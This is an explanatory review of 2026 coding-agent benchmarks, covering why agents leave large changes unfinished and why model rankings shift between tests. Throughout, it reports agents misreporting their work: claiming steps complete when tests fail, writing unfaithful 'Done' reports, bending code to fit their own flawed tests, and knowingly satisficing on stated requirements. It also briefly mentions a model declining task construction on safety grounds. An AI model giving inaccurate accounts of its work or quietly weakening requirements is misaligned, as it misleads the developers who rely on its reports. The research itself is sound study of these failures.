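FrontierCode combines the two methods. Tests check what the code does, and a model reviews qualities such as readability. For tasks with many valid solutions, a model can also adjust the names in a test to match the agent's code before the test runs, which would let the treasurer's "Download" button pass. But no method settles what should count as essential. One FrontierCode task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every existing warning in the program. On a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, used the new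 function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, so a test of the output would pass. The project's maintainer had made using the new function for every line a blocker, because otherwise the lines would end up in different places if somebody later changed where warnings go. Under Lu and colleagues' scoring, missing that one criterion reduces the score for the whole change to zero, whereas *ExpertCrowd-SWE* would have capped the score.

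## Why coding agents leave large changes unfinished

On the warnings task, Claude Opus 4.8 only half met a requirement it already had. Other agents fail a criterion because nobody told them about it, because an earlier mistake kept them from meeting it, or because they thought they had met it. The submitted code usually doesn't show which of these happened.

Researchers can look for the cause by reading the agent's log, the record of its reasoning, commands and messages, to find where the work went wrong. They can also remove one suspected cause, run the agents again and see whether they finish more tasks. The second method gives stronger evidence because a log doesn't show what would have happened without the suspected cause. None of the studies below used the Alibaba team's 273 tasks, so they can't explain why GPT-6 Astra left about 201 of them unfinished.

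### When the agent has every requirement

An agent may leave a change unfinished because it doesn't know everything the change requires. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested this in a simulated software company. The agent receives a brief handoff note and one of 101 assignments, each in a different real repository, and has to find out what to build. Many of the requirements are known only to some of its 26 simulated colleagues, who each have particular responsibilities and limited knowledge. Others are in workplace records, and some of the evidence conflicts.

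*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the study, reports that the handoff note averages a little over 200 words. The agent has eight hours and needs information from about six colleagues. The average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files, several times more than a typical solution in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*.

Hidden tests check the new behavior. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of them and completed 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

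Xuan then gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start. Their test pass rates each rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model completed more assignments.

This rules out the idea that the agents lacked only information, because in that case the completion rate should have risen sharply. Missing requirements may still be harmful, since an assignment can lack one requirement and also contain a bug somewhere else, and supplying the requirement doesn't fix the bug. In the sports club's export, for example, if the treasurer had mentioned the access check in the ticket, the agent would probably have met that criterion, but the ignored filter would still have kept the task from counting as complete.

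If every assignment counts equally, the average share of tests passed in GPT-6 Astra's unfinished assignments rose from about 60% to about 77%. That is useful progress for a developer who plans to take over the work. The completion counts are also too small to rule out a modest improvement, since 8 successes out of 101 are compatible with a true rate between 4% and 15%. But even at 15%, the agent would leave most assignments unfinished despite having every requirement.

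*Take It From Here* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that take over an existing project. The project's requirements have changed, and the agent has to work out which ones still apply. Six agent setups attempted 37 requests. They delivered everything 4.95% of the time when they worked from the project's history, and 8.11% of the time when they got the updated requirements. If each setup tried each request once, that is 11 and 18 complete deliveries out of 222. Having the right requirements may have helped, but more than 90% of deliveries were still incomplete. Most of the code built properly and left existing features intact, but didn't do what the request asked.

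Some of these failed attempts miss only a small share of the requirements. In *RealCLI* (2026), a test of agents that work at the command line, 45.7% of failed attempts passed at least 90% of their checks, counting only attempts with complete instructions and a full record of checks. They usually failed on boundary conditions, interfaces or output requirements.

### How known requirements get lost

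Logs from the simulated company show how agents missed some requirements. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible for the matter, yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it didn't always follow up. When a colleague asked it to wait, it never came back to the question in 153 of 450 cases, according to Cornelißen. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent no messages in an average run and learned less than 2% of what its colleagues knew.

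Claude Opus 5.5 also failed to implement some requirements correctly even though it knew them. These errors accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement. In 49 runs, it stopped before finishing the assignment.

The 56% fits with the experiment that supplied everything in advance, but it is weaker evidence than that experiment. The detailed log analysis covers only Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra did the classifying. The researchers call the links between behavior and results exploratory. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues, and a human colleague might have sent a reminder or answered the question the next morning without being asked again.

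### When mistakes pile up

Later code in a large change depends on earlier code, so an early mistake can spoil what follows. *Multi-step SWE* grades the work at each step to show when things go wrong. In one task, the agent writes a Java program that runs code in the Lua 5.1 language, then upgrades it one version at a time to Lua 5.5. Each step has its own instruction, hidden checks and time limit of two to four hours, and starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous step. The agent can continue after failing a step and may repair old mistakes later, but the task counts as solved only if every step earned full credit when the agent submitted it.

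*Multi-step SWE* reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 36.7% of the steps but solved the whole task in only 6.9% of its attempts (19 of 276). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps and solved the whole task in 18.5%. GPT-6 Astra did best on migrations, which move an old program to newer technology. It solved 17.3% of those and 2.5% of version upgrades like the Lua task.

The share of attempts still on track, meaning that they had passed every step so far, fell as follows:

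| | First fifth of the steps | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.7% | 19.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| All nine models | 34.9% | 9.0% |

This decline alone doesn't show that mistakes accumulate. An attempt that fails one step is permanently excluded from the share, so the share would fall even if earlier mistakes had no effect on later steps. The share of steps passed, which can recover, fell less steeply, from 40.7% to 27.8%. Many attempts also failed at the first step, before mistakes could accumulate. When a task starts from scratch, that step requires a complete working system, and the reference solution for the first version of a PHP interpreter is about 37,000 lines long.

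Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. This suggests that one failure may lead to another, but the figures pool nine models and 69 tasks, and a weak model on a hard task will often fail twice in a row without the first failure causing the second. Most of the graders also retest old behavior at each step, so a single bug can cause several steps to fail until the agent fixes it.

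One task shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The agent builds a tool that processes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, then updates it through 14 versions of Ethereum's rules. Of 36 attempts, 15 passed the first step, and between 13 and 16 passed each of the next six. The number dropped to between 3 and 6 only in the last three steps, which added new kinds of transactions and difficult cryptography. The drop seems to reflect harder work more than accumulated damage. Starting each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones would show whether the agent does better without that damage, but *Multi-step SWE* leaves this test to future work.

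### The same request on sound and broken code

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* includes a test of this kind with smaller requests. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent gets each request in a new conversation, continues from the code it left after the previous one, and never learns whether it passed. The ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests when given each one on its own, but 51% of the chains. GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2% of the chains, third behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.

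An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 20 requests would pass all of them only 36% of the time, so the drop from 95% to 51% is not evidence of accumulating damage. The agents did better than 36% because a chain counts as complete if everything works at the end, even when the agent repaired some of it late.

The best evidence comes from giving agents the same request on different existing code. When their own earlier code had passed its hidden tests, agents did almost as well on it as on the developers' code, within 4 points for every model. When the existing code contained a mistake that nobody had pointed out, agents failed the same request 9 to 19 points more often than on the developers' code. This comparison counts only failures of the new request's own tests, so it doesn't simply count the old bug again.

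Failures became more frequent as mistakes accumulated. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when no earlier request had failed, 92.2% after one failure, 86.0% after two and 61.1% after three or more. Some of that decline may come from difficult projects, which produce more failures both early and late. The same-request comparison avoids much of this problem.

In a second intervention, agents received a message after each failed request saying only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair their work. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes this way, or between a quarter and a half if the message named the failing test. Repaired mistakes no longer hurt later requests, although the mistakes that agents manage to repair may also be the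 less damaging ones. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a working test broke.

So undetected mistakes cause later failures, at least in chains of requests. Within one large change, the effect could be smaller because the agent remembers what it did earlier, at least until its context window fills up, or larger because it also keeps any mistaken idea that led to the bug.

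### Declaring the work done

One vague message helps a lot, yet agents usually have time to find more of these mistakes themselves. In *Multi-step SWE*, only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step used 24% to 37% of its time budget, leaving well over an hour unused.

To find out why the agents stopped, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label 2,157 final reports without knowing which model wrote them or whether the step had passed. Among the failed steps:

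- In 52%, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no problem.
- In 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, typically with 66 minutes left.
- In 19%, it left no final report.
- In 3%, it gave the time limit as a reason for stopping.

Steps that agents reported as complete without reservations still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps, so such a report was weak evidence of completion. It was stronger evidence from some models than from others. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 26% of the steps it reported this way, compared with 43% of its steps overall. For Grok 4.7, the rates were 82% and 86%.

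Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar problem in the simulated company, where each agent ends its work with a handoff note. Xuan found that 31% of the requirements Opus 5.5 reported as completed failed their tests, and Cornelißen gives the counts as 255 out of 826. That rate is for single requirements, so it isn't comparable with the 26% above, which is for whole steps. At that rate, a long handoff note is still nearly useless as proof that everything works, because a developer would have to check every item to find the failures.

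A false report can be an honest mistake, and it is often based on something true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch, a separate line of development, while the pull request it was supposed to update followed a different branch in someone else's copy of the project. In another case, an agent had to ensure that database tables had certain indexes, which speed up searches. After two tests passed, it announced that all tasks were complete. But its code exited early for tables that already had a multi-column key, so it would never restore missing indexes on those tables.

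In both cases the tests passed, but they didn't cover the part that was wrong. An agent's own tests are often little better than no evidence. *FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents extend a program in stages, found that 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's latest test passing. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of stages that ended on a passing test also passed the hidden tests. In 94.9% of stages after a failure, the agent didn't notice the earlier error.

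One reason is that an agent bases its tests on the same understanding of the request as its code. If the treasurer's agent doesn't think of the filter, it won't test the filter either. Sometimes a test even makes the code worse. In *Multi-step SWE*, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server and had the official standard for email commands in its workspace. It reversed the order of one command's arguments, contrary to the standard, to match a test it had written.

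In successful attempts, agents more often compared the program with something outside their own expectations. On one migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library called Guice without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another attempt, the agent made the same upgrade but undid it after comparing the new program's behavior with the original's and noticing the difference. This example from the logs doesn't show how many failures such comparisons would prevent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* provides stronger evidence, because the researchers supplied the outside check and more chains succeeded. Asking a model to review the code was not an adequate substitute, because the models judged correctly whether an implementation worked only 53% of the time.

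### Settling for less than the request asks

In some failures, the agent considers a correct solution and then rejects it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough. Under their definition, three things have to happen:

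1. The agent considers an approach that meets a requirement as the task states it.
2. It commits to a different approach that doesn't.
3. It accepts that approach for a reason that doesn't follow from the task description.

The paper's main example is a task in cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data into structured objects. If some fields fail to convert, the new feature has to keep the fields that worked and let the user supply new data for the others. The request requires this to happen "while preserving structured fields", so the new data must not change a field that has already converted.

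An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which is correct. But this would have lost a failed field's original error message if the new data didn't cover that field. To keep the message, the agent decided to merge all the old data with all the new, although the task didn't require keeping it. The new data could then overwrite fields that had already converted, which the agent described in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code passed 67 of 69 tests, and the task counted as failed.

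An ordinary review can miss this kind of problem because the agent doesn't regard its choice as a mistake. Wang and Zhang therefore ask about it indirectly. Just before the agent starts to write code, they send it a message in which they pose as maintainers who may revise the task description. They ask where the agent concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from what the task states, and the agent lists each such requirement with its choice and its reason. Advising on the wording gives the agent a reason to report choices it is happy with, which it wouldn't have as a developer.

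They tried this on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two other AI agents independently labelled the reports, and one of the authors settled their disagreements. The reasons fell into four types:

| Reason | What the agent concludes | Reports by GPT-5.6 Luna | Reports by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something that the chosen approach satisfies | 36 | 77 |
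| Narrowed scope | Some of the cases it covers will never come up | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | It conflicts with another requirement, so it can give way | 13 | 23 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's 90 reports came from 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's 227 came from 105. These numbers don't measure how often satisficing makes a task fail, because they include cases where the agent was still undecided, and nobody checked whether each reported choice would have broken the requirement in the final code. Asking an agent about departures from the description may also prompt it to find some. But the count excludes compromises the agent makes after it starts coding.

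### What happens when the agent has to reconsider

Wang and Zhang's correction method, SATISFIX, starts with this report. In the next message, they admit that the first one didn't come from the maintainers, apologise, and tell the agent that the task hasn't changed. They also ask it to list the alternatives to each reported choice and plan how to check them against the description and the code, without deciding anything yet. In a final message, they tell the agent to carry out the checks, keep or change each choice, and finish the task.

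On the cattrs task, the agent reported that its plan violated a strict reading of the requirement. After rereading the description, it decided to apply new data only to the failed fields and found a way to keep the original error message. The new code passed all 69 tests.

Wang and Zhang compared SATISFIX with three older methods of self-correction. With GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE, averaged over four runs, the results were:

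| Method | What the agent does | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works as usual | 44.25% | $0.64 |
| DeCRIM | Splits the description into requirements and checks its work against each | 44.25% | $0.65 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its work over several rounds | 46.24% | $2.02 |
| ProgCo | Writes and runs a program to verify its work | 46.24% | $0.81 |
| SATISFIX | Reports its compromises and reconsiders them | 50.22% | $0.90 |

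The gain of about 6 points over the unmodified agent is probably real, since it is three times the standard error estimated from the variation between runs. The 4-point advantage over Self-Refine is less certain, at only about 1.7 standard errors. But Self-Refine also costs more than twice as much, and its extra rounds of work didn't help much when the agent kept judging its choices by the same reasoning.

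Two other models also improved on DeepSWE, DeepSeek V4 Flash by 3.8 points and Qwen3.8-27B by 5.5. The average gain across the three was 5.09 points. On the hard subset of SWE-bench Pro, Wang and Zhang tried five models, not including GPT-6 Astra, and all five improved, by an average of 7.06 points. That subset has only 51 tasks, so each model's gain amounts to between two and six extra tasks.

The researchers removed one part of the method at a time to find out which part matters. When they asked about departures from the description directly, without the adviser role, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 43.4% of the DeepSWE tasks, no more than the unmodified agent. It solved 47.8% when they kept the role but skipped the reconsideration, and 49.6% with the full method. The role therefore seems to matter most, but each version ran only once, and the largest difference was seven tasks (49 versus 56). Repeated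 runs of the unmodified agent typically differ from their average by about three tasks.

GPT-5.6 Luna improved mostly on tasks where it had reported a compromise, which is better evidence that the method works for the stated reason. The share solved rose from 47.1% to 55.7% on those 61 tasks, but only from 40.9% to 42.3% on the other 52. DeepSeek V4 Flash's results fit this explanation less well. Its share rose from 51.1% to 67.6% on tasks with one or two reported compromises, but fell from 54.2% to 44.4% on tasks with three or more. Wang and Zhang suggest that a plan built on many compromises may be hard to reconsider all at once.

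SATISFIX prevented about one in nine of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures on DeepSWE. Either satisficing causes only a small share of these failures, or SATISFIX prevents only some of it. The method intervenes once, before the agent writes any code, so it would not help with an agent that finishes coding, reports a failing check and stops with an hour left.

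## Why the leading model changes from test to test

GPT-6 Astra finished first on the Alibaba team's benchmark, but it came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and sixth on sudo L7. Opus was also well ahead of it on *Multi-step SWE*, and in SWE-CoWork's simulated company, which of the two led depended on the score used. Chance explains some of these changes, since many of the gaps are only a task or two. The order also depends on how researchers score the work, which tasks they choose and which other models they test.

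### Completing more tasks while meeting fewer requirements

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, score the same runs in two ways, and a different model leads on each score. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, was built at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong and has 61 tasks from 34 repositories. Each task grows over two to eight stages as a user asks for more. In the drawing program Excalidraw, for example, the user can already create connected shapes from a menu and then asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape.

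Twelve models attempted every task in three separate ways:

1. The agent gets all the requirements upfront and works in a single session.
2. The agent gets one request at a time, and nobody tells it about mistakes.
3. The agent gets one request at a time, plus up to two chances per stage to fix mistakes. Another model describes the failures to it as a user would.

A task counts as complete only if every requested feature works at the end and the tests of the program's original behavior still pass. GPT-6 Astra completed 59.0% of the tasks when given everything upfront, 68.9% with staged requests and 72.1% with corrections, the highest rate in all three settings. Each setting started from the untouched repository, so the runs with corrections didn't build on the upfront attempts. The twelve models together did worst with everything upfront (40.3%) and best with corrections (64.1%), although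 the staged settings also gave them more sessions.

Feng and colleagues sort related behaviors into requirement groups, about 3.4 per task, and measure the average share of groups that work at the end, which is close to a criteria score. With corrections, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met 86.5% of the groups, Kimi K3 84.6% and GPT-6 Astra 82.2%. But Astra completed 44 tasks, one more than each of the other two.

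The difference comes from the unfinished tasks. Astra left 17 unfinished here and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash left 18, but Astra's contained less working software. The subtraction that gave 59% for the Alibaba team's benchmark gives 36% for Astra's unfinished tasks and 54% for Flash's.

Broken builds are part of the reason. Across all twelve models, 69 runs failed mainly because the agent's change stopped the program from building or running, and 65 of those met no requirement group. Three of Astra's runs failed this way, but none of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's did. Assuming those three runs scored zero, the gap between the two models would have shrunk from 4.3 points to about 1.6 if they had scored 54% instead. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tended to miss narrower things, such as older ways of calling a function or the exact format of an output.

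Astra also narrowly failed some tasks. On one in Socket.IO, a library for real-time messaging, it confused an object that represents a worker process with the process's identifier. It met one of the two requirements but still failed the other after receiving two failure reports. Eight of the other eleven models completed the task.

Neither lead is large enough to show which model is better with corrections. Astra's 95% interval for completion runs from 59.8% to 81.8%, and the interval for the models one task behind runs from 58.1% to 80.4%. All twelve models completed the same 14 tasks and none completed another nine, so only the remaining 38 tasks separate them. When given the full description upfront, however, Astra completed 36 tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 26. A user who plans to provide a full description and let the model work alone therefore has more reason to choose Astra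 than one who will test each version and report what's broken.

A further score takes that user's effort into account. For each stage, the agent gets a value q:

- 1 if the first stage works on the first response, or a later stage already works before the user asks for it
- 0.5 if a later stage works on the first response after the user asks
- 0.2 if it works after one correction and 0.08 after two
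- 0 if it doesn't work within the allowed attempts

An incomplete task scores zero. A completed task with K usable stages scores the geometric mean of its stage scores, (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_K)^(1/K). Three stages without corrections typically earn 0.63, and a single correction on the second stage lowers that to 0.46. Astra leads this ranking with 46.5%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is sixth with 40.8%. The same DeepSeek runs rank first, joint second or sixth, depending on the score used. The weights reflect a judgment about how annoying corrections are, and a more patient user could reasonably choose different ones.

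### What a strict score adds

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, usually written SlopCodeBench, also has agents extend their own code. Its 36 problems, which include a backup scheduler and a spreadsheet grader, contain 196 checkpoints where new requirements arrive. The agent sees a specification with examples but no tests, and each checkpoint counts toward three scores:

- **Core:** the program passes the checkpoint's core tests.
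- **Isolated:** it passes all the tests for that checkpoint.
- **Strict:** that checkpoint and every earlier one in the problem are solved.

At extra-high effort in Codex, GPT-6 Astra scored 69.4% core (136 checkpoints), 31.6% isolated (62) and 16.3% strict (32). Of the 104 checkpoints it lost between core and strict, it lost 74 by failing the checkpoint's own non-core tests, which presumably include the edge cases that the agent has to work out from the specification. It lost the other 30 because of an earlier checkpoint.

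The strict score also depends on whether the program meets earlier requests. If the treasurer's program exports expenses correctly but an earlier request for monthly reports never worked, the export can pass in isolation and still fail the strict rule. A strict success also requires the model to have passed every earlier checkpoint in the problem. Astra had 32 strict successes across 36 problems, so on average it completed less than one checkpoint per problem before its first failure.

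Each score has a different leader. Astra is first on the strict score, two checkpoints ahead of GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol is first on the isolated score, one checkpoint ahead of Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on the core score with 145 checkpoints, nine more than Astra, but it solved only 28 by the strict score. Opus may be better at getting the main behavior working and Astra at finishing the details, but a difference of four strict checkpoints is weak evidence for that.

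### Almost every test passed, and still no solved task

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest scoring rule here, counting a task as solved only if every hidden test passes. Its 17 tasks, which include a library for the YAML data format and a navigation filter, require agents to build software from scratch. The agent starts with an empty folder, a document describing the product and a definition of the interfaces it must provide. It then has two hours to rebuild an existing open-source project that has been renamed.

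GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks when run in the Codex harness, more than any other combination of model and harness. On the two tasks it failed, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. It solved 12 tasks in the OpenCode harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode and 11 in Claude Code, and it passed 387 of 388 tests on one of the tasks it failed in OpenCode.

| Model and harness | Tasks solved | Average share of hidden tests passed |
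|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 15 of 17 | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 14 of 17 | 99.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 12 of 17 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 11 of 17 | 99.5% |

Partial credit would give these four nearly the same score, while the all-or-nothing rule separates them by as many as four tasks. Because each task has several hundred tests, the rule is also especially sensitive to faulty tests. Yang and colleagues check that a reference implementation passes the tests and that deliberately faulty implementations fail. But the reference comes from the original project, so it could pass a test that depends on a quirk the product document doesn't make clear. No model solved the navigation filter, although one came within four tests. That could be because the task is hard or because it is flawed.

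The near misses look very different from Astra's unfinished tasks on the Alibaba team's benchmark, where it met about 59% of the criteria. This doesn't mean that Astra is better at building software than at modifying it, because a suite of several hundred tests contains many checks of ordinary behavior that any mostly working program will pass. The first eleven projects are also well known, and the models had very likely seen them in training.

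Of the 172 unsuccessful runs across all models, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, but 51 never received a complete result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or exited without submitting anything. Both kinds of run score zero. Each combination attempted each task only once, so Astra's one-task lead could easily disappear in a second round.

### Other tasks, other rivals

Even with the same scoring rule, the choice of tasks can change which model leads. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) takes 100 tasks from several older benchmarks and requires the agent to complete each task and satisfy a simulated user's preferences. GPT-6 Astra led with 48%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 42% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 40%. Astra led on the tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Opus on those from SWE-bench-Live, and Sol on those from DeepSWE. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 65.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and none of the DeepSWE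 tasks, although attempts that never ran or hit a grading error also count as failures. With more tasks from DeepSWE and fewer from SWE-bench Pro, Sol might have come first overall.

Astra seems strong at work that involves operating a program. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), where agents repair software using what they see and do on the screen, its average success rate was 59.9%, almost 18 points above the next model's. This is consistent with OpenAI's emphasis on computer use at the launch. Its command-line results are less exceptional. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), it ranked second on software and reverse engineering, just behind Qwen 3.8 Max, and fourth on systems tasks, but scored 0.79 out of 1 on interactive games, where the average model scored 0.40.

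A model can also lead a category without being the best choice for every task in it. Astra repaired 11 of the 29 computer games in *CUA-SWE*, more than any other model, but the screen-using models together repaired 17. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the task scores of Astra and Opus 5.5 correlate at only 0.42. The two models' scores differ by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

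The leader also depends on which models were tested. FeatureLoop runs every model in Anthropic's Claude Code but includes no Claude model, so Astra ranked first there without competing against Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. Yang and colleagues left out Fable 5.1 because it sometimes declined to proceed, on safety grounds, while they were building the tasks. Snorkel AI also lists the top three models on SWE-bench CLI, which tests changes across several files of open-source projects. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 16.6%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1. Astra isn't among the three, but it may not have been tested.

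### What averages hide

The choice of tests matters even for an index, which combines several tests and so should depend less on any one of them. On launch day, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 70 to 67 on the Coding Agent Index. Six days later, on 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported both at 62. Claude Opus 5 went from one point ahead of Astra to two points behind.

A change of tests probably explains most of this. The Coding Agent Index is the plain average of three benchmarks. Version 1.4 included Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Artificial Analysis' Chinese results page, *编程智能体基准测试*. Version 1.5 replaced it with Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' German methodology page, *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*. The scores from 9 September include the newer test, on which Astra did well.

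Those scores also show how an average can point the wrong way for a particular use:

| Component, 9 September | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 56% | 37% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a repository) | 62% | 54% |
| DeepSWE (implementing changes) | 68% | 72% |
| Whole index | 62 | 55 |

Astra leads the older model by seven points overall but trails it by four points on DeepSWE, the component most similar to the Alibaba team's tasks. A developer who mainly wants large changes to existing code would learn more from the DeepSWE score than from the overall score.

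The index has since changed again, and version 2.1 replaces DeepSWE with a version of FrontierCode, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. FrontierCode has 132 tasks and Terminal-Bench has 66, but they have equal weight, so one Terminal-Bench task affects the index as much as two FrontierCode tasks. They also score unfinished work differently. A FrontierCode submission that passes every blocking check gets between 70% and 100%, while Terminal-Bench records only a pass or a fail.

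Epoch AI doesn't average the scores directly. Epoch AI places models on a common scale and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which converts a position on the scale into an expected score. In its basic form, the curve is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − d)))

Here x is the model's index value, d is the value at which a model is expected to score 50%, and a is the steepness of the curve. Fable 5.1 leads Astra 167 to 164 on the software-engineering index, but the resulting gap in benchmark scores depends on d and a, so it isn't necessarily three percentage points. On a hypothetical benchmark with d = 164, Astra's expected score would be 50%, while Fable's would be 65% if a were 0.2 and 54% if a were 0.05.

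A single score also can't show that a model is unusually good at one kind of task and weak at another. Lee reports that Astra leads Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index by 166 to 164, helped by a record 170 in mathematics. Someone who used the overall index to choose a coding model would pick Astra, even though it ranks below Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index.

### The scores side by side

| Test | Date | Task | What the score counts | Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model |
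|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLoop, all requirements upfront | 2026 | Extend existing software | Tasks with everything working | Claude Code | 59.0% | 52.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FeatureLoop, with corrections | 2026 | Extend existing software in stages | Tasks with everything working | Claude Code | 72.1% | 70.5% (four models) |
| FeatureLoop, with corrections | 2026 | Extend existing software in stages | Average share of requirement groups met | Claude Code | 82.2% | 86.5% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
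| SlopCodeBench, core | Undated | Extend the agent's own code | Checkpoints passing core tests | Codex or Claude Code | 69.4% | 74.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| SlopCodeBench, isolated | Undated | Extend the agent's own code | Checkpoints passing all their own tests | Codex | 31.6% | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| SlopCodeBench, strict | Undated | Extend the agent's own code | Checkpoints solved along with all earlier ones | Codex | 16.3% | 15.3% (GPT-6 Sol) |
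| Zero2Repo | October 2026 | Build software from scratch | Tasks passing every hidden test | Codex (Astra), OpenCode (Opus) | 88.2% | 82.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Epoch AI software index | 2026 | Many benchmarks | Position on a fitted scale | Varies | 164 | 167 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Coding Agent Index | 3 September 2026 | Three benchmarks | Average score | Codex or Claude Code | 67 | 70 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
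| Coding Agent Index | 9 September 2026 | Three benchmarks | Average score | Codex or Claude Code | 62 | 62 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Scores can be compared within a row but not down a column. Astra didn't get worse between the two dates of the Coding Agent Index, and its 88.2% on Zero2Repo doesn't show that building a program is easier than extending one. The Epoch values aren't percentages. The 16.3% on SlopCodeBench is a share of checkpoints, so it can't be compared with a share of whole tasks.

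The 59.0% in the top row is the score most comparable to the Alibaba team's 26.4%, because both count fully completed changes to existing software. But Astra scored 59.0% in a rival company's harness, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much harder the Alibaba tasks are.

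## What can change a score besides the model

A benchmark score can change by ten points or more while the model stays the same. Researchers have measured this by repairing faulty tasks, cutting off internet access, switching harnesses and extending time limits. Some of these changes raise scores and others lower them, so a low completion rate may reflect the test as much as the model.

### Faulty tasks mostly lower scores

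People and language models reviewed Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 command-line tasks before release, and testers tried to cheat on them. Even so, within months the project's public trackers held more than 50 reports of defects. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found problems in 28 of the tasks. In 16, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the task's release. Eight allowed too little memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one of these problems.

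The repaired version is Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers ran 19 agents on both versions, and the average pass rates on some tasks changed enormously:

| Task | What the researchers changed | Pass rate in 2.0 | Pass rate in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, tests and resource limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
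| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions and memory limit | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions and tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| query-optimize | Instructions and time limit | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

On the first five tasks, agents had often produced valid solutions that the old tests rejected. Across all 28 repaired tasks, pass rates rose on 17, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. Many of the falls are small enough to be chance, but the pass rate on overfull-hbox fell because the old test had accepted wrong answers. A broken build had left that test with nothing to compare the output against.

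The average pass rate on the repaired tasks rose from about 35% to 48%, which adds about four points to the average score on the whole benchmark. Individual agents' scores moved by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and making a hard task solvable helps only an agent that is good enough to solve it. Faulty tasks can therefore make strong and weak models look more alike than they are.

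### The repairs to SWE-bench Pro

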